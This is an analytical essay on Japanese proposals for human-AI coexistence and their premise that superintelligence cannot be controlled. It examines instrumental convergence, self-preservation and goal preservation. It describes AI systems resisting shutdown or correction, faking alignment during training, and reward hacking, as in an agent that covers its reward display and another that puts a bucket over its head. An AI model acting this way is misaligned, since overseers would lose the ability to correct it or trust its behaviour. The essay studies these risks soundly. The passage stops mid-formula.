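# Why Japanese coexistence proposals treat superintelligence control as impossible

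## What the Japanese coexistence proposals are

The Japanese coexistence proposals are a series of papers, essays and public statements, begun in 2023, about how humanity could live alongside superintelligence that it cannot control. Their main author is Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Superintelligence, which some of the texts call ASI (artificial superintelligence), is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Most research on the safety of such systems looks for ways to keep them under human direction or give them aims that people would endorse. Yamakawa and his co-authors value that work but plan for the case in which it falls short. In that case, they aim for coexistence, or symbiosis, in which humans and AIs live together and protect each other's well-being.

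"Japanese" here refers to where the texts come from. The group is small and does not represent the Japanese government or Japanese AI research as a whole. Yamakawa does see a cultural element. According to an opinion column that NDTV published, he told Nikkei Asia that people in Asia are more likely to see machines as peers than as adversaries. The column also cites an Ipsos survey in which 25% of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with 64% of Americans. The question was about products, so the answers reveal little about attitudes toward superintelligence.

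### People and organisations

Yamakawa trained in physics and engineering, joined Fujitsu's laboratories in 1992 and later edited the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). His profile on LessWrong, an online forum long used to debate AI risk, lists brain-inspired general AI among his specialities. In 2015 he co-founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Tokyo non-profit that he now chairs. He wrote the earliest text of the series with Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo's engineering school.

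The group's other base is the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). In slides for a forum on AI governance, its chair, Takahashi (2024), described its work as research on the risks between AI and humanity, community building, and outreach. According to the slides, its directors include Yamakawa and Yusuke Hayashi, who became one of Yamakawa's regular co-authors. Yoshinori Okamoto, another co-author, considers rights for AI an important element of any symbiosis with superintelligence.

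### From the life revolution to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter

The series begins with its most radical proposal, that humans hand the governance of technology to a society of AI agents. Yamakawa and Matsuo made it in *Life revolution scenario*, a preprint published on 7 March 2023. In November 2023, Yamakawa published a Japanese report on branching scenarios. Its English version, dated 3 January 2024, is the oldest post on his LessWrong page. The report sets out the scenarios in a flowchart that leads to five possible worlds. Some branches depend on human choices, such as whether anyone can halt the race to build superintelligence, and others on the character of the AI, such as whether it is benevolent towards life on Earth. Yamakawa considers two of the worlds relatively desirable for humanity: one in which the status quo roughly continues and one in which a benevolent superintelligence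 looks after people.

On 20 June 2024, Yamakawa (2024) proposed a new research field, Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*. The singularity here is the point after which AI more intelligent than humans dominates events. The field would start from the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes, and study how people could adapt and survive while keeping as many of their present values as possible. Yamakawa warned that his Japanese background might bias the project and asked for ideas from other cultures.

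The June text aimed at the survival and welfare of humankind, but the goal soon widened. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024), a JSAI technical report, discusses the well-being of both humans and AI and good relations between them.

In early 2025 the group began to seek a wider audience. Okamoto announced a PSS workshop for 3 March in Pennsylvania, as part of AAAI-25, a large international AI conference. On 27 February, Yamakawa posted an English text on his vision for the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA), a proposed global liaison body between humanity and other forms of intelligence. The Japanese technical-report version, *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025), bases the plan on the hypothesis that advanced AI may, under certain conditions, converge on benevolent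 values. Yamakawa adopts this hypothesis partly because, he reasons, human efforts would be futile if no such convergence were possible. This is a reason to act as though the hypothesis were true, but it doesn't show that it is.

The best-known and shortest text is the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, a single sentence that Yamakawa published under his own name on 13 June 2025. It describes symbiosis among "diverse intelligences", including humans and AIs, as humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future. The announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), came three days earlier and scheduled the release for a session at Interop Tokyo. The manifesto's early signatories included the mathematician Shunichi Amari, the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who holds that advanced AI is uncontrollable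 in principle. The sentence is general enough to attract people who disagree about much else, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory thinks about control.

Yamakawa then turned to how ethical norms might arise among AIs themselves, and posted essays on this programme, Emergent Machine Ethics, in August and December 2025. On 1 January 2026, ALIGN launched its Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, chaired by Yamakawa, which gave the whole effort an institutional base. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) wrote that the chapter would build on the legacy of PSS and the NAIA vision, and that its mission was still to be worked out. The chapter's council includes a legal philosopher, a phenomenologist and a computational neuroscientist as well as AI researchers.

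In February 2026 Yamakawa posted an essay in whose title he accepts Yampolskiy's impossibility results and asks whether an AI society needs an immune system. He then posted a more theoretical piece on the conditions under which things persist. In March a group with members from ALIGN, Kyoto University and several other institutions issued the second version of *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026). They criticise alignment through unilateral control, but the harm that concerns them is social polarisation made worse by algorithms that optimise for engagement, so their criticism doesn't depend on superintelligence existing. On 9 June Yamakawa presented his work on persistence at JSAI's annual conference, in the session *AI and Society* (2026), where Misaki Inoue spoke on communication among superintelligences as a foundation for ethics.

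### Control, alignment and influence

The debate over the proposals depends on distinguishing control, alignment and influence, which people confuse in everyday speech. Control here means humans' lasting ability to determine what an AI does, including by correcting or stopping it against its own aims. Alignment means giving an AI aims that match what its makers or humanity want. Influence means changing the probability that AI systems act well towards humans, without the power to determine what they do. An AI's aims are the outcomes its behaviour steers towards, whether or not it is conscious.

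Suppose an AI runs a country's power grid. It decides how much each plant generates and, in a shortage, which districts lose power. One evening supply falls short, and the engineers want to keep the power on in the district with the hospital.

- Humans can overrule it. The AI's plan cuts the district off, the engineers order otherwise, and the order takes effect. They could do the same in ten years' time, with a much more capable system. This is control.
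- Nobody can overrule it, but it shares their aims. The district stays on because the AI also puts hospitals first. This is alignment without control, and it may be perfectly safe. If the makers got the aims slightly wrong, though, nobody can put them right afterwards.
- Humans can only persuade it. The AI has aims of its own, and the engineers can offer it reasons or something it needs, such as repair crews. Say that their offer raises the chance that the hospital keeps its power from 50% to 80%. They have had real influence, and one time in five the lights go out anyway.
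- It ignores them. Nothing the engineers say or offer changes the odds. The hospital may still have power, if that happens to suit the AI.

All four grids look the same on a mild day with power to spare. The differences appear only when the AI's aims diverge from what the engineers want, so a long record of good service does not by itself show that anyone is in control.

The boundaries can also move. An AI that depends on people to make its chips and repair its lines has a reason to listen to them only until it can manage without them. In a preprint on how AI systems could maintain themselves without human help, Yamakawa suggested that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century with current technology, but that human assistance could bring it much closer. He used the common-sense knowledge of large language models to assess how difficult each necessary technology would be, so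 the figure is a rough guess. If it is roughly right, the persuadable grid could keep listening to its engineers for a long time.

PSS sets aside the grid that humans can overrule and looks for ways to live tolerably on the others. A reader of the manifesto's announcement doubted that this is possible, objecting that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would itself require solving the alignment problem or the control problem, since otherwise the AI will eventually do something that people consider catastrophic. On this view, only the first two grids are safe. Another reader replied that the manifesto does not imply that coexistence would be equal, and that it encourages a search for ways humanity could keep some of its flourishing even if control fails. This reply fairly defends research into influence, but it fits the announcement less well, because *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*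 itself calls for "equal coexistence with AI".

Many of these texts describe humanity coexisting with an AI society, meaning many AI agents that interact, divide work and develop norms among themselves. A real power grid might well run this way, with thousands of agents that forecast demand, trade electricity and schedule repairs. Engineers could then stop any single agent but still not control what the network as a whole does, because the other agents would work around the missing one.

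### Four strengths of "control is impossible"

The claim that humans cannot control superintelligence comes in at least four strengths, and evidence for one may do nothing for another.

The strongest claim is that control is *logically impossible*, meaning that no method could ever provide it because the idea contradicts itself or conflicts with a theorem. Only an argument from definitions or a mathematical proof could establish this, since however many attempts fail, the next one might succeed.

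A weaker claim is that control is *impossible to guarantee*, meaning that nobody can prove in advance that a given method will work in every case. The engineers might successfully overrule their AI for a hundred years without ever having had such a proof. People cross bridges and board aircraft without guarantees, so this claim is alarming only if losing control would be far worse than those failures. If one failure could end humanity, nobody could learn from it and try again, so a risk that would be acceptable for a bridge may be unacceptable for superintelligence.

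Control may also be *not achievable in time*, meaning that superintelligence would arrive before a method of controlling it is ready. Either date can change. Yamakawa and Matsuo wrote in 2023 that control of AI more intelligent than humans may be difficult but is "not entirely impossible", and that the time left may be short. Someone who accepts only this claim has a reason to want slower development, since delay would help even if research on control went no faster.

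Finally, control may be *not sustainable for long*. Humans control the system at first but lose control later, perhaps because it improves itself or its aims drift. If control has a 1% chance of failing for good each year, it survives a century with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, and over a long enough period failure is practically certain. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year because the overseers learn, the risks add up to only 2%, and the chance that control never fails is about 98%. Some risk every year is therefore not enough to support the claim, which also needs a reason why the risk would not shrink quickly, for example that the AI improves faster than its overseers do.

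If control is logically impossible, the three weaker claims follow, but none of them implies that control is logically impossible. Control could work even if someone proved that nobody can guarantee it, and a method that arrives too late is still a possible method. The weaker claims are also largely independent of each other. A method could be ready in time and hold for centuries without a guarantee, or it could come with a perfect guarantee but arrive a decade after superintelligence.

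Preparing for coexistence makes sense if there is a serious chance that control will come too late or not last, even if control is possible. Yamakawa called PSS prudent preparation. He allowed in the PSS text that humanity might decide to halt development, or that somebody might find a revolutionary way to control a superior intelligence, in which case the results of PSS might go unused.

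## How strongly the Japanese texts claim that control is impossible

The Japanese texts sound increasingly certain over time that humans will lose control of superintelligence. In 2023, Yamakawa and Matsuo called control difficult. By 2026, ALIGN was writing that control imposed from outside fails in principle. But the claim changed less than the wording, and even the strongest statements leave open the possibility that someone could control a superintelligence by some means.

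### The wording from 2023 to 2026

The life revolution paper, the branching scenarios, the PSS proposal and the manifesto's announcement mark most of the steps up to mid-2025. Another came in August 2024, when Yamakawa (2024) reworked the first half of the life revolution paper for a conference as *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, after the original had been withdrawn from a journal. On 4 December 2025, *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues, 2025) contrasted a Control Paradigm, which keeps AI under human direction, with a Symbiosis Paradigm, which lets humans and AIs form shared ethics. The AI Alignment Network's 2026 web page *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* has the strongest wording.

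| Date | Text | Wording on control | Nearest of the four strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yamakawa and Matsuo, life revolution | Difficult but "not entirely impossible" | Not achievable in time |
| November 2023 | Branching scenarios | No foolproof method, though people may prolong control | Impossible to guarantee; not sustainable for long |
| June 2024 | Yamakawa, PSS | Humans cannot control it as they wish, but a "non-zero possibility" of a solution remains | None: a working premise |
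| August 2024 | Yamakawa, digital life forms | "Not entirely impossible" for advanced AI, but "fundamentally unfeasible" for a whole society of digital life forms | Not achievable in time; unclear for the society |
| June 2025 | *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* | Control measures "may lose effectiveness" | Not sustainable for long, as a possibility |
| December 2025 | Yamakawa and colleagues, Emergent Machine Ethics | Maintaining control is "infeasible" | Not sustainable for long |
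| 2026 | AI Alignment Network | Imposed control fails "in principle" | Logically impossible, but only for human monitors |

In the branching scenarios, one branch of the flowchart depends on whether people can keep superintelligence under control, which may be possible for a time. While control lasts, humanity's fate depends on how well it manages its other risks. After that, it depends on whether the AI is benevolent. Yamakawa listed three things that could extend the period of control: technical methods, governance, and the AI's need for human help in running chip factories. That need gives humans influence rather than control, so part of what he counted as control in 2023 could remain even if control were proved impossible.

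Yamakawa's statements in the summer of 2024 are the best evidence that the wording changed more than the claim. On 20 June he made uncontrollability the premise of PSS. On 14 August he repeated his 2023 sentence that control is "not entirely impossible", with the same three citations, but changed the advice that follows it. Preparing for AI that goes astray was "a solid response" in 2023 and "essential" in 2024. The August paper also contains the much stronger remark that humans cannot manage societies of digital life forms, because the scale and intricacy of such societies exceed human understanding. The two statements are compatible, as the example of a power grid run by many agents showed. But people can partly control a system they don't fully understand, as central banks do with national economies. It's unclear whether central banks could still do this if everyone in the economy were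 smarter than the bankers.

Yamakawa's writing in Japanese from that year makes no stronger claim. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), a short piece for a university symposium, Yamakawa (2024) wrote that keeping superintelligence under control may become difficult. He thought that alignment research has limits because it treats superintelligence as a mere tool to control. He proposed "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligence adjust to each other while each recognises the other's sovereignty and dignity. Part of his reason was moral. If an AI tries to survive and reacts to its situation with something like pain, he argued, consistency requires people to respect it. This is a reason people *should not* control such an AI even if they could, so it doesn't support the claim that control is impossible.

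The claims remained hedged until mid-2025. In the NAIA proposal, Yamakawa wrote of a risk that AI could "potentially exceed human control". According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025), the organisers' account of a public event in Tokyo that July, he described superintelligence as "difficult for humans to fully control". The word "fully" leaves open the possibility that partial control would be enough.

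Yamakawa and colleagues dropped most of the hedging in December 2025. They still wrote in their main text that the limits of human supervision "suggest" that the Control Paradigm becomes infeasible in the era of superintelligence, but in their table comparing the two paradigms they simply called it "infeasible". They also defined the Control Paradigm more broadly, to include training a model on human ratings of its answers, which is a method of alignment rather than control. They listed uncertainty about how far superintelligence will have more power than humanity as a limitation of their work. This makes the infeasibility of control uncertain too, because a superintelligence without a large advantage in power might be containable.

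The 2026 page has the strongest wording but also allows the largest exception. The AI Alignment Network writes of Yampolskiy's results, "We accept this impossibility", but contends that they assume a human monitor and that networks of AI monitors can therefore avoid them. (Yampolskiy has argued that AI monitors would fail too.) The proposed AI immune system would detect deviant AI agents and neutralise them within 15 to 30 seconds, and its procedure for escalating threats moves from dialogue to restriction, then isolation, and finally human judgement. If the monitors did what people wanted, this would be a form of control exercised through machines. The impossibility "in principle" therefore applies to humans who monitor AI themselves and impose their own standards on it. It doesn't cover every method of control, and the AI Alignment Network hopes that the one described on the page will work.

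The practical conclusion did become stronger. In 2024 Yamakawa offered PSS as a complement to alignment research, for use if other measures fell short. By the end of 2025 he and his co-authors were calling for AI safety research to move from the Control Paradigm to the Symbiosis Paradigm.

### The three prerequisites of PSS

In the PSS text, Yamakawa broke down the premise that humans cannot control superintelligence as they wish into three parts.

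- *Superintelligence arrival realism.* Superintelligence beyond human control will very probably arrive, because the technology looks increasingly achievable and stopping its development would be hard.
- *Superintelligence-centred long-termism.* A superintelligence that survives will want to maintain its software and the hardware that supports it. (This has little to do with longtermism in moral philosophy, which concerns how much weight people should give to the far future.)
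- *Conditional preservation of human values.* Given the first two, people should look for ways to adapt and survive while keeping their present values as far as possible.

None of the three is a reason to think that control will fail. The first assumes it will, by describing superintelligence as "beyond the control of human abilities" and then adding that such a thing is likely to appear, and the third is an aim. The second comes closest, because an AI that wants to survive has a motive to resist being switched off, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would also have the means to defeat every precaution.

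The second prerequisite also concerns only the superintelligence "that survives". It is plausible over a long enough time, because if some AIs care about their own survival and others don't, those that do will probably be more common after a few centuries. But the first superintelligence that people build, which is the first they would have to control, might not care about its own survival.

Yamakawa's list of possible research topics includes ways to attack a superintelligence, such as a worldwide switch for electromagnetic pulses, and bluffing about kill switches that don't exist. He added that such measures could destroy trust between humans and the superintelligence. The list makes sense if humans can't control superintelligence *as they wish* but may still be able to threaten or damage it.

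### How likely failure must be

Preparing for control to fail requires much less evidence than giving up on control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 10% chance of a tolerable future if control fails, and that research on coexistence raises this to 15%. If control has a 20% chance of failing, the research improves humanity's overall chance of a tolerable future by one percentage point. If control has only a 2% chance of failing, the gain is a tenth of a point, which for eight billion people is equivalent to eight million lives in expectation. The research would therefore be worth a good deal of money even to someone who thought that control would almost certainly hold.

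Now suppose that giving up on control and putting all effort into coexistence raises coexistence's chance of success to 30%. If *q* is the chance that control would have held, and if control always leads to a tolerable future, then pursuing both gives a chance of *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.15. This is less than 30% only if *q* is below about 18%, so abandoning control makes sense only when it is at least about 82% likely to fail. On the same numbers, preparing for coexistence makes sense even when control is 98% likely to hold.

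Attempts at control might also make coexistence harder. Yamakawa and colleagues suggested that how people treat present-day AI may shape a later superintelligence's view of humanity. If failed attempts at control reduced the chance of coexistence from 15% to 5%, giving up would be the better choice whenever control had less than about a 26% chance of holding. That makes giving up easier to justify, but failure would still have to be about three times as likely as success. A "non-zero possibility" of a solution is consistent with odds that bad or much better, so the PSS text supports preparation but doesn't settle whether to abandon control.

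However, the group doesn't propose to abandon control immediately. The December 2025 framework starts with humans giving values to AI through established alignment techniques, and later has humans and AI influence each other. At the Tokyo event, Yamakawa described a sequence of human-led, collaborative and finally AI-led governance. Calling control "infeasible" doesn't establish when each stage should end.

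### Where the premise comes from

The claim in these texts that superintelligence would escape control came mostly from abroad. Yamakawa and Matsuo cited three works to support their 2023 statement that control may be difficult: a 2012 article on the motives of advanced agents by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a 2015 book on the singularity by the British AI researcher Murray Shanahan, and Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of the ways AI could become dangerous. In the PSS text, Yamakawa cited Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on the arrival of AI beyond human control. He cited the same book and a 2008 paper by the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro on AI's motive to survive. His warning that human values would be hard to preserve came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Even *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (Yamakawa, 2024), which explored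 a hopeful possibility, set it against Bostrom's thesis that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

The wording hardened as the group drew on stronger claims by Yampolskiy. Yamakawa and Matsuo used his 2016 classification of dangers to support the word "difficult", which a classification of dangers can justify. By November 2023, Yamakawa was citing a 2022 work by Yampolskiy for the statement that no foolproof method exists. The 2026 page cites his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, as the theoretical basis for the words "in principle". The page also describes failing benchmarks and fast-moving societies of AI agents, but these observations can't show that something is impossible in principle, so that part of the claim depends on Yampolskiy's arguments.

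Some of the reasoning originated in Japan. Yamakawa and Matsuo supported the broader point that technology has outgrown humans' ability to govern it by citing a paper Yamakawa gave at a conference in Japan in 2018. They set out their case in a type of diagram that Japanese engineers developed for studying failures. The proposals for what to do are even more distinctive. Yamakawa published conditions for peace within an AI society in 2019, four years before the life revolution paper, and his idea of using brain-like AI as an interpreter between people and superintelligence comes from his work on brain-inspired AI. The Symbiosis Paradigm also has foreign sources. One of its theoretical foundations is Organic Alignment, a proposal by Emmett Shear and colleagues at the company Softmax to model cooperation among AIs on cooperation among living cells.

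### Astro Boy and the eight million gods

Yamakawa first presented PSS as independent of any culture, and regarded his own Japanese background as a possible source of bias. The June 2025 announcement in *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* instead presents a Japanese background as an advantage. It cites a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions, and contrasts this with a Western focus on guardrails and alignment.

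At the Tokyo event a month later, Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher at Kyoto Tachibana University and an early signatory, recalled that he "almost reflexively said yes" when Yamakawa asked him to sign. He attributed this to his childhood love of *Astro Boy*, Osamu Tezuka's story of a robot boy who lives among humans. Participants also proposed a world of many AIs with diverse values, modeled on Shinto's "eight million gods", the countless spirits that inhabit nature. They thought this would be more stable than rule by a single superintelligence. Matsubara suggested that people in Christian cultures find equality with AI harder to accept because they see humans as rulers of the world.

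Japanese culture may well explain why coexistence appeals to some Japanese researchers, but it doesn't explain well why they expect control to fail. Affection for robots is no reason to think they can't be controlled, and the image of a world of many gods describes how AIs might share power, not whether humans could control them. The main sources cited for the premise that control is impossible are Bostrom, Omohundro and Yampolskiy, none of whom writes from within Japanese culture. Yampolskiy also signed the manifesto, so the appeal of coexistence isn't limited to people raised in that culture.

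Japan has not always welcomed clever machines. Matsubara, who worked for years on programs that play shogi (Japanese chess), told the audience that researchers received threats when computers began to challenge human players. The panel also gave reasons unrelated to Christianity for the manifesto's slow progress. Some people expect AI to overtake humans so quickly that coexistence seems unrealistic. Employees of AI companies hesitate to sign because their employers officially describe AI as a tool, and others instinctively fear a more intelligent being. The evidence for a cultural explanation consists largely of anecdotes from people who already support the project, and a few of those anecdotes count against the explanation.

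### Disagreement within Japan

Matsubara supports coexistence without relying on Yamakawa's premise that control is impossible. Some researchers object to the word "symbiosis" because they see AI as only a tool, which can't be anyone's equal. Matsubara replied that a tool can also be a partner. Astro Boy, for example, exists to make people happy and is also their companion. Computers now beat every human at shogi, yet the leading player, Sota Fujii, trains with shogi programs, and interest in human professionals has grown. On this view, people could coexist with AI while still controlling it, so the case for coexistence would not depend on control failing.

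The shogi example shows that a machine can far surpass people at something and remain under their control. But a shogi program has no goals beyond the game, and Fujii can turn off his computer whenever he likes. We can infer little from the example about an AI that could anticipate being turned off and had reasons to prevent it. Yamakawa thinks present alignment research reaches its limits when it treats superintelligence as a mere tool.

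In *The Age of Superintelligence*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo make the opposite assumption, that an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, happens under safe control. They don't argue that control will work. They acknowledge that in tests models have occasionally lied to people or tampered with their own rewards, point to continuing research on the problem, and then exclude uncontrollable AI from their discussion. The paper therefore shows that not all researchers in Japan start from Yamakawa's premise, but it doesn't give evidence that the premise is false.

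Their superintelligence is also easier to control than his. It exists when, for every cognitive test Γ, there is a model *M* whose score at least equals the human score:

∀Γ ∃*M*: Γ<sub>*M*</sub> ≥ Γ<sub>*H*</sub>

Ishizaki and Sugiyama's definition allows a different model to win each test and counts a tie with humans as a win. A large collection of specialised programs, each slightly better than people at one thing, would meet it, although nobody would expect that collection to take over the world. The definition also includes an AI that can create the winning model in a finite time. This is closer to what worries Yamakawa, but it still doesn't require a single system that far exceeds people in almost everything.

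They expect a grim future even if control succeeds. Human labour would lose its economic value, and the world would divide into those who possess superintelligence and those who don't. The possessors would decide what everyone else may do and stop them from acquiring comparable technology, an arrangement the authors call "broken communism". If they are right, the assumption that control always leads to a tolerable future was too generous. If it does so only half the time, then with the earlier numbers, giving up on control would be the better choice whenever control had less than about a 43% chance of holding, instead of 18%. Doubts about the people in control can therefore strengthen the case for coexistence without proof that control is impossible.

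## Arguments from animals, self-preservation and the limits of supervision

The Japanese texts support their premise with citations and three informal arguments. The first is a comparison between humans and animals, the second is a prediction that AI will come to put its own survival first, and the third is a list of ways human supervision could break down.

### Tigers, elephants and gorillas

Humans control tigers and elephants, which are far stronger than they are, because humans are more intelligent. Yamakawa and Matsuo used this comparison in 2023 to argue that AI more intelligent than humans would destabilise human rule, and Yamakawa repeated it in the branching scenarios. Set out in steps, the argument is:

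1. Humans control animals that are physically stronger than they are.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. In general, the more intelligent party controls the less intelligent one.
4. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans.
5. Humans would therefore not control a superintelligence.

Yamakawa and Matsuo explain the general rule by saying that intelligent, curious beings accumulate knowledge and skills faster than others. This fits the tiger example, since an unarmed person can't control a tiger, and rifles and cages came from many people's work over generations. It also means that a new superintelligence would face everything humanity has learned, rather than a single person. But an AI that could read all of that knowledge and copy itself might soon catch up.

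The rule that greater intelligence always brings control is doubtful, because every example has humans in charge. It is also false as it stands, because less able people often direct more able ones. A patient who knows no medicine decides whether the surgeon operates. In the 1940s, American officials who could not have done the physics ran the project that built the atomic bomb, and in 1954 the government revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the project's main laboratory.

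However, these arrangements depend on conditions that a superintelligence might not meet. The surgeon is better than the patient at surgery but not at everything. The patient can ask another surgeon, and the first one needs the fee, fears the courts and wants many of the same things from life as the patient does. A second opinion on a superintelligence would probably have to come from another AI, which might have reasons to side with it. It's also unclear how a court could deter a program that can copy itself. So the human cases show that the less able can control the more able, but also that this control depends on conditions that may fail as the gap in ability widens. In the branching scenarios, Yamakawa concluded only that control would be hard to keep up "over an extended period", which is about as much as the analogy can support.

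Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas and humans descend from the same ancestors, but gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas are a better warning than tigers because hardly anyone set out to subdue them, and people mostly wanted their forests for other uses. Russell doesn't conclude that control is impossible. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to defer to them.

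His proposal uses the biggest difference between the two cases, which is that gorillas didn't design humans. Gorillas couldn't choose what humans would want, test them in confinement first, or decide not to create them, but people can do all of this with AI. Yamakawa and Matsuo recognise this difference and describe giving AI human values as a strategy that uses humanity's position as AI's creator, but they argue that such values won't last. The animal analogy therefore can't support the premise unless their argument about AI's goals is also sound.

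### From friendly goals to survival

That argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People give an advanced AI a goal that is good for humanity.
2. Whatever its goal, the AI will achieve more of it if it survives.
3. A sufficiently intelligent AI will therefore pursue its own survival.
4. Over time, survival will matter more to it than the original goal.
5. An AI that puts its survival first will escape human control.

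The claim that the AI will pursue survival applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (goals pursued for their own sake) will seek the same means. Omohundro reached this idea in 2008 through microeconomics. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his paper as arguing that any efficient goal-directed system will tend to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an AI that runs a power grid can't keep a hospital lit next winter if someone has shut the AI down by then, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no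 value on its own existence.

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom inferred from this that control is impossible. Omohundro defined his "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", a phrase Bostrom quotes, which implies that designers may be able to control them. Bostrom also treated convergence as only one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. Another is to ask what its designers intended, since designers competent enough to give an AI a stable goal can expect it to pursue that goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) similarly recommends managing these tendencies instead of treating them as failures to eliminate. On that view, designers must allow for an AI's interest in its own survival, as engineers allow for heat in an engine, but they can still build the AI.

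Convergence doesn't support the separate claim that survival will come to matter *more* than the original goal. The grid AI has a reason to stay on because it aims to power the hospital. If it could stay on only by cutting off the hospital for good, that reason would disappear. Yamakawa and Matsuo have in mind goals that an AI can never finish achieving, such as making as many paper clips as possible. An AI with such a goal might spend nearly all its time on survival and resources, and an observer might be unable to tell it from one that cared about nothing else. But it would still be securing itself for the sake of the goal, so if the goal included people's welfare, harming people would count as a loss.

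### The agent that papers over its display

Yamakawa and Matsuo illustrate the drift with an example from a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. A display shows a number for how well an AI agent is doing its job, and a camera reads that number to determine the agent's reward. The agent can earn a high number by working well, or it can stick a piece of paper with a higher number over the display.

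The trick is possible because two descriptions of the reward fit everything that has happened to the agent so far. The reward might be the number on the display or the number the camera sees. These are always the same when nothing comes between the camera and the display, so the agent cannot learn from ordinary experience which one is the reward. Putting the piece of paper between them makes the two numbers differ. If the reward then goes up, it depends only on what the camera sees, and the agent's best plan is to keep the paper in place. Since people might take the paper down, the agent also has a reason to stop them, and survival, resources and freedom from interference would all help it do so.

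This is a good reason to worry, but the example doesn't show a friendly goal giving way to survival. The agent's goal was always to get a high reading, which its makers mistook for the goal of doing the job well. The example therefore belongs to a different argument, that people fail at the start because they give the AI a goal that is good for humanity only under ordinary conditions.

### Why a friendly AI should stay friendly

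Goal preservation, an agent's tendency to protect its present goals from change, is a convergent sub-goal, like self-preservation. Bostrom called it "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". Deleting a program may not hinder its goals if a copy with the same goals keeps running, but a program whose goals are changed will work towards something else. Yamakawa and Matsuo list survival, self-preservation, resource acquisition, freedom from interference and self-improvement as convergent sub-goals, but not goal preservation, unless they meant freedom from interference to cover it.

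The omission matters because goal preservation counts against their argument. If convergence is strong enough to make a friendly AI pursue survival, it also gives that AI a reason to stay friendly and to resist any change that would put survival first, just as it gives a dangerous AI a reason to resist correction. The argument must therefore also assume either that people will give the AI the wrong goal or that something other than convergence will make its goals unstable.

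Goal preservation doesn't keep people in control, though, because an AI that protects its friendly goals would also resist people's attempts to change them. This would be alignment without control, as with the grid that keeps the hospital's power on but that nobody can overrule. If the makers got the goals slightly wrong, the AI would defend the mistake and might also hide it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing systems of many AI agents, describes how an AI could pursue its makers' objective during training only to preserve its own.

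People do give AIs the wrong goals. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects well-known cases from small systems. In one, researchers mistakenly rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another, they correctly rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys, but it came to value the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Neither agent could have threatened anyone, so the cases show that the problem is real but not how serious it would be in a superintelligence.

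An AI that starts with good goals might later change them. Bostrom wrote that an agent might alter its own final goals to win the trust of others, to satisfy their preferences about its goals, to become a kind of agent it already wants to be, or to save storage space by dropping a goal that hardly ever makes a difference. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that makes itself honour every contract so that others will deal with it. That change might make an AI safer for people, but in an AI society, other AIs could refuse to work with a friendly AI until it gives up its loyalty to humans.

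Selection is probably the best argument for the drift that Yamakawa and Matsuo expect. As with the second prerequisite of PSS, AIs that care about their own survival could come to outnumber the rest, even if no individual AI changed its goals. This requires a population of AIs that vary, reproduce and compete. If people limit copying, or if one friendly AI comes to dominate the others, selection has little effect.

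### Whether rational agents keep their goals

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has, because by the time the goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer has it. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose her goal and never finish. The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

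The two sides differ over which goals an agent uses to judge the future. Let *V*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) be the value that the agent's goal at time *t* gives to the state of the world at that time, and let time 0 be the present. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal maximises the expected value of

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

while an agent that judges each moment by the goal it will have at that moment maximises the expected value of

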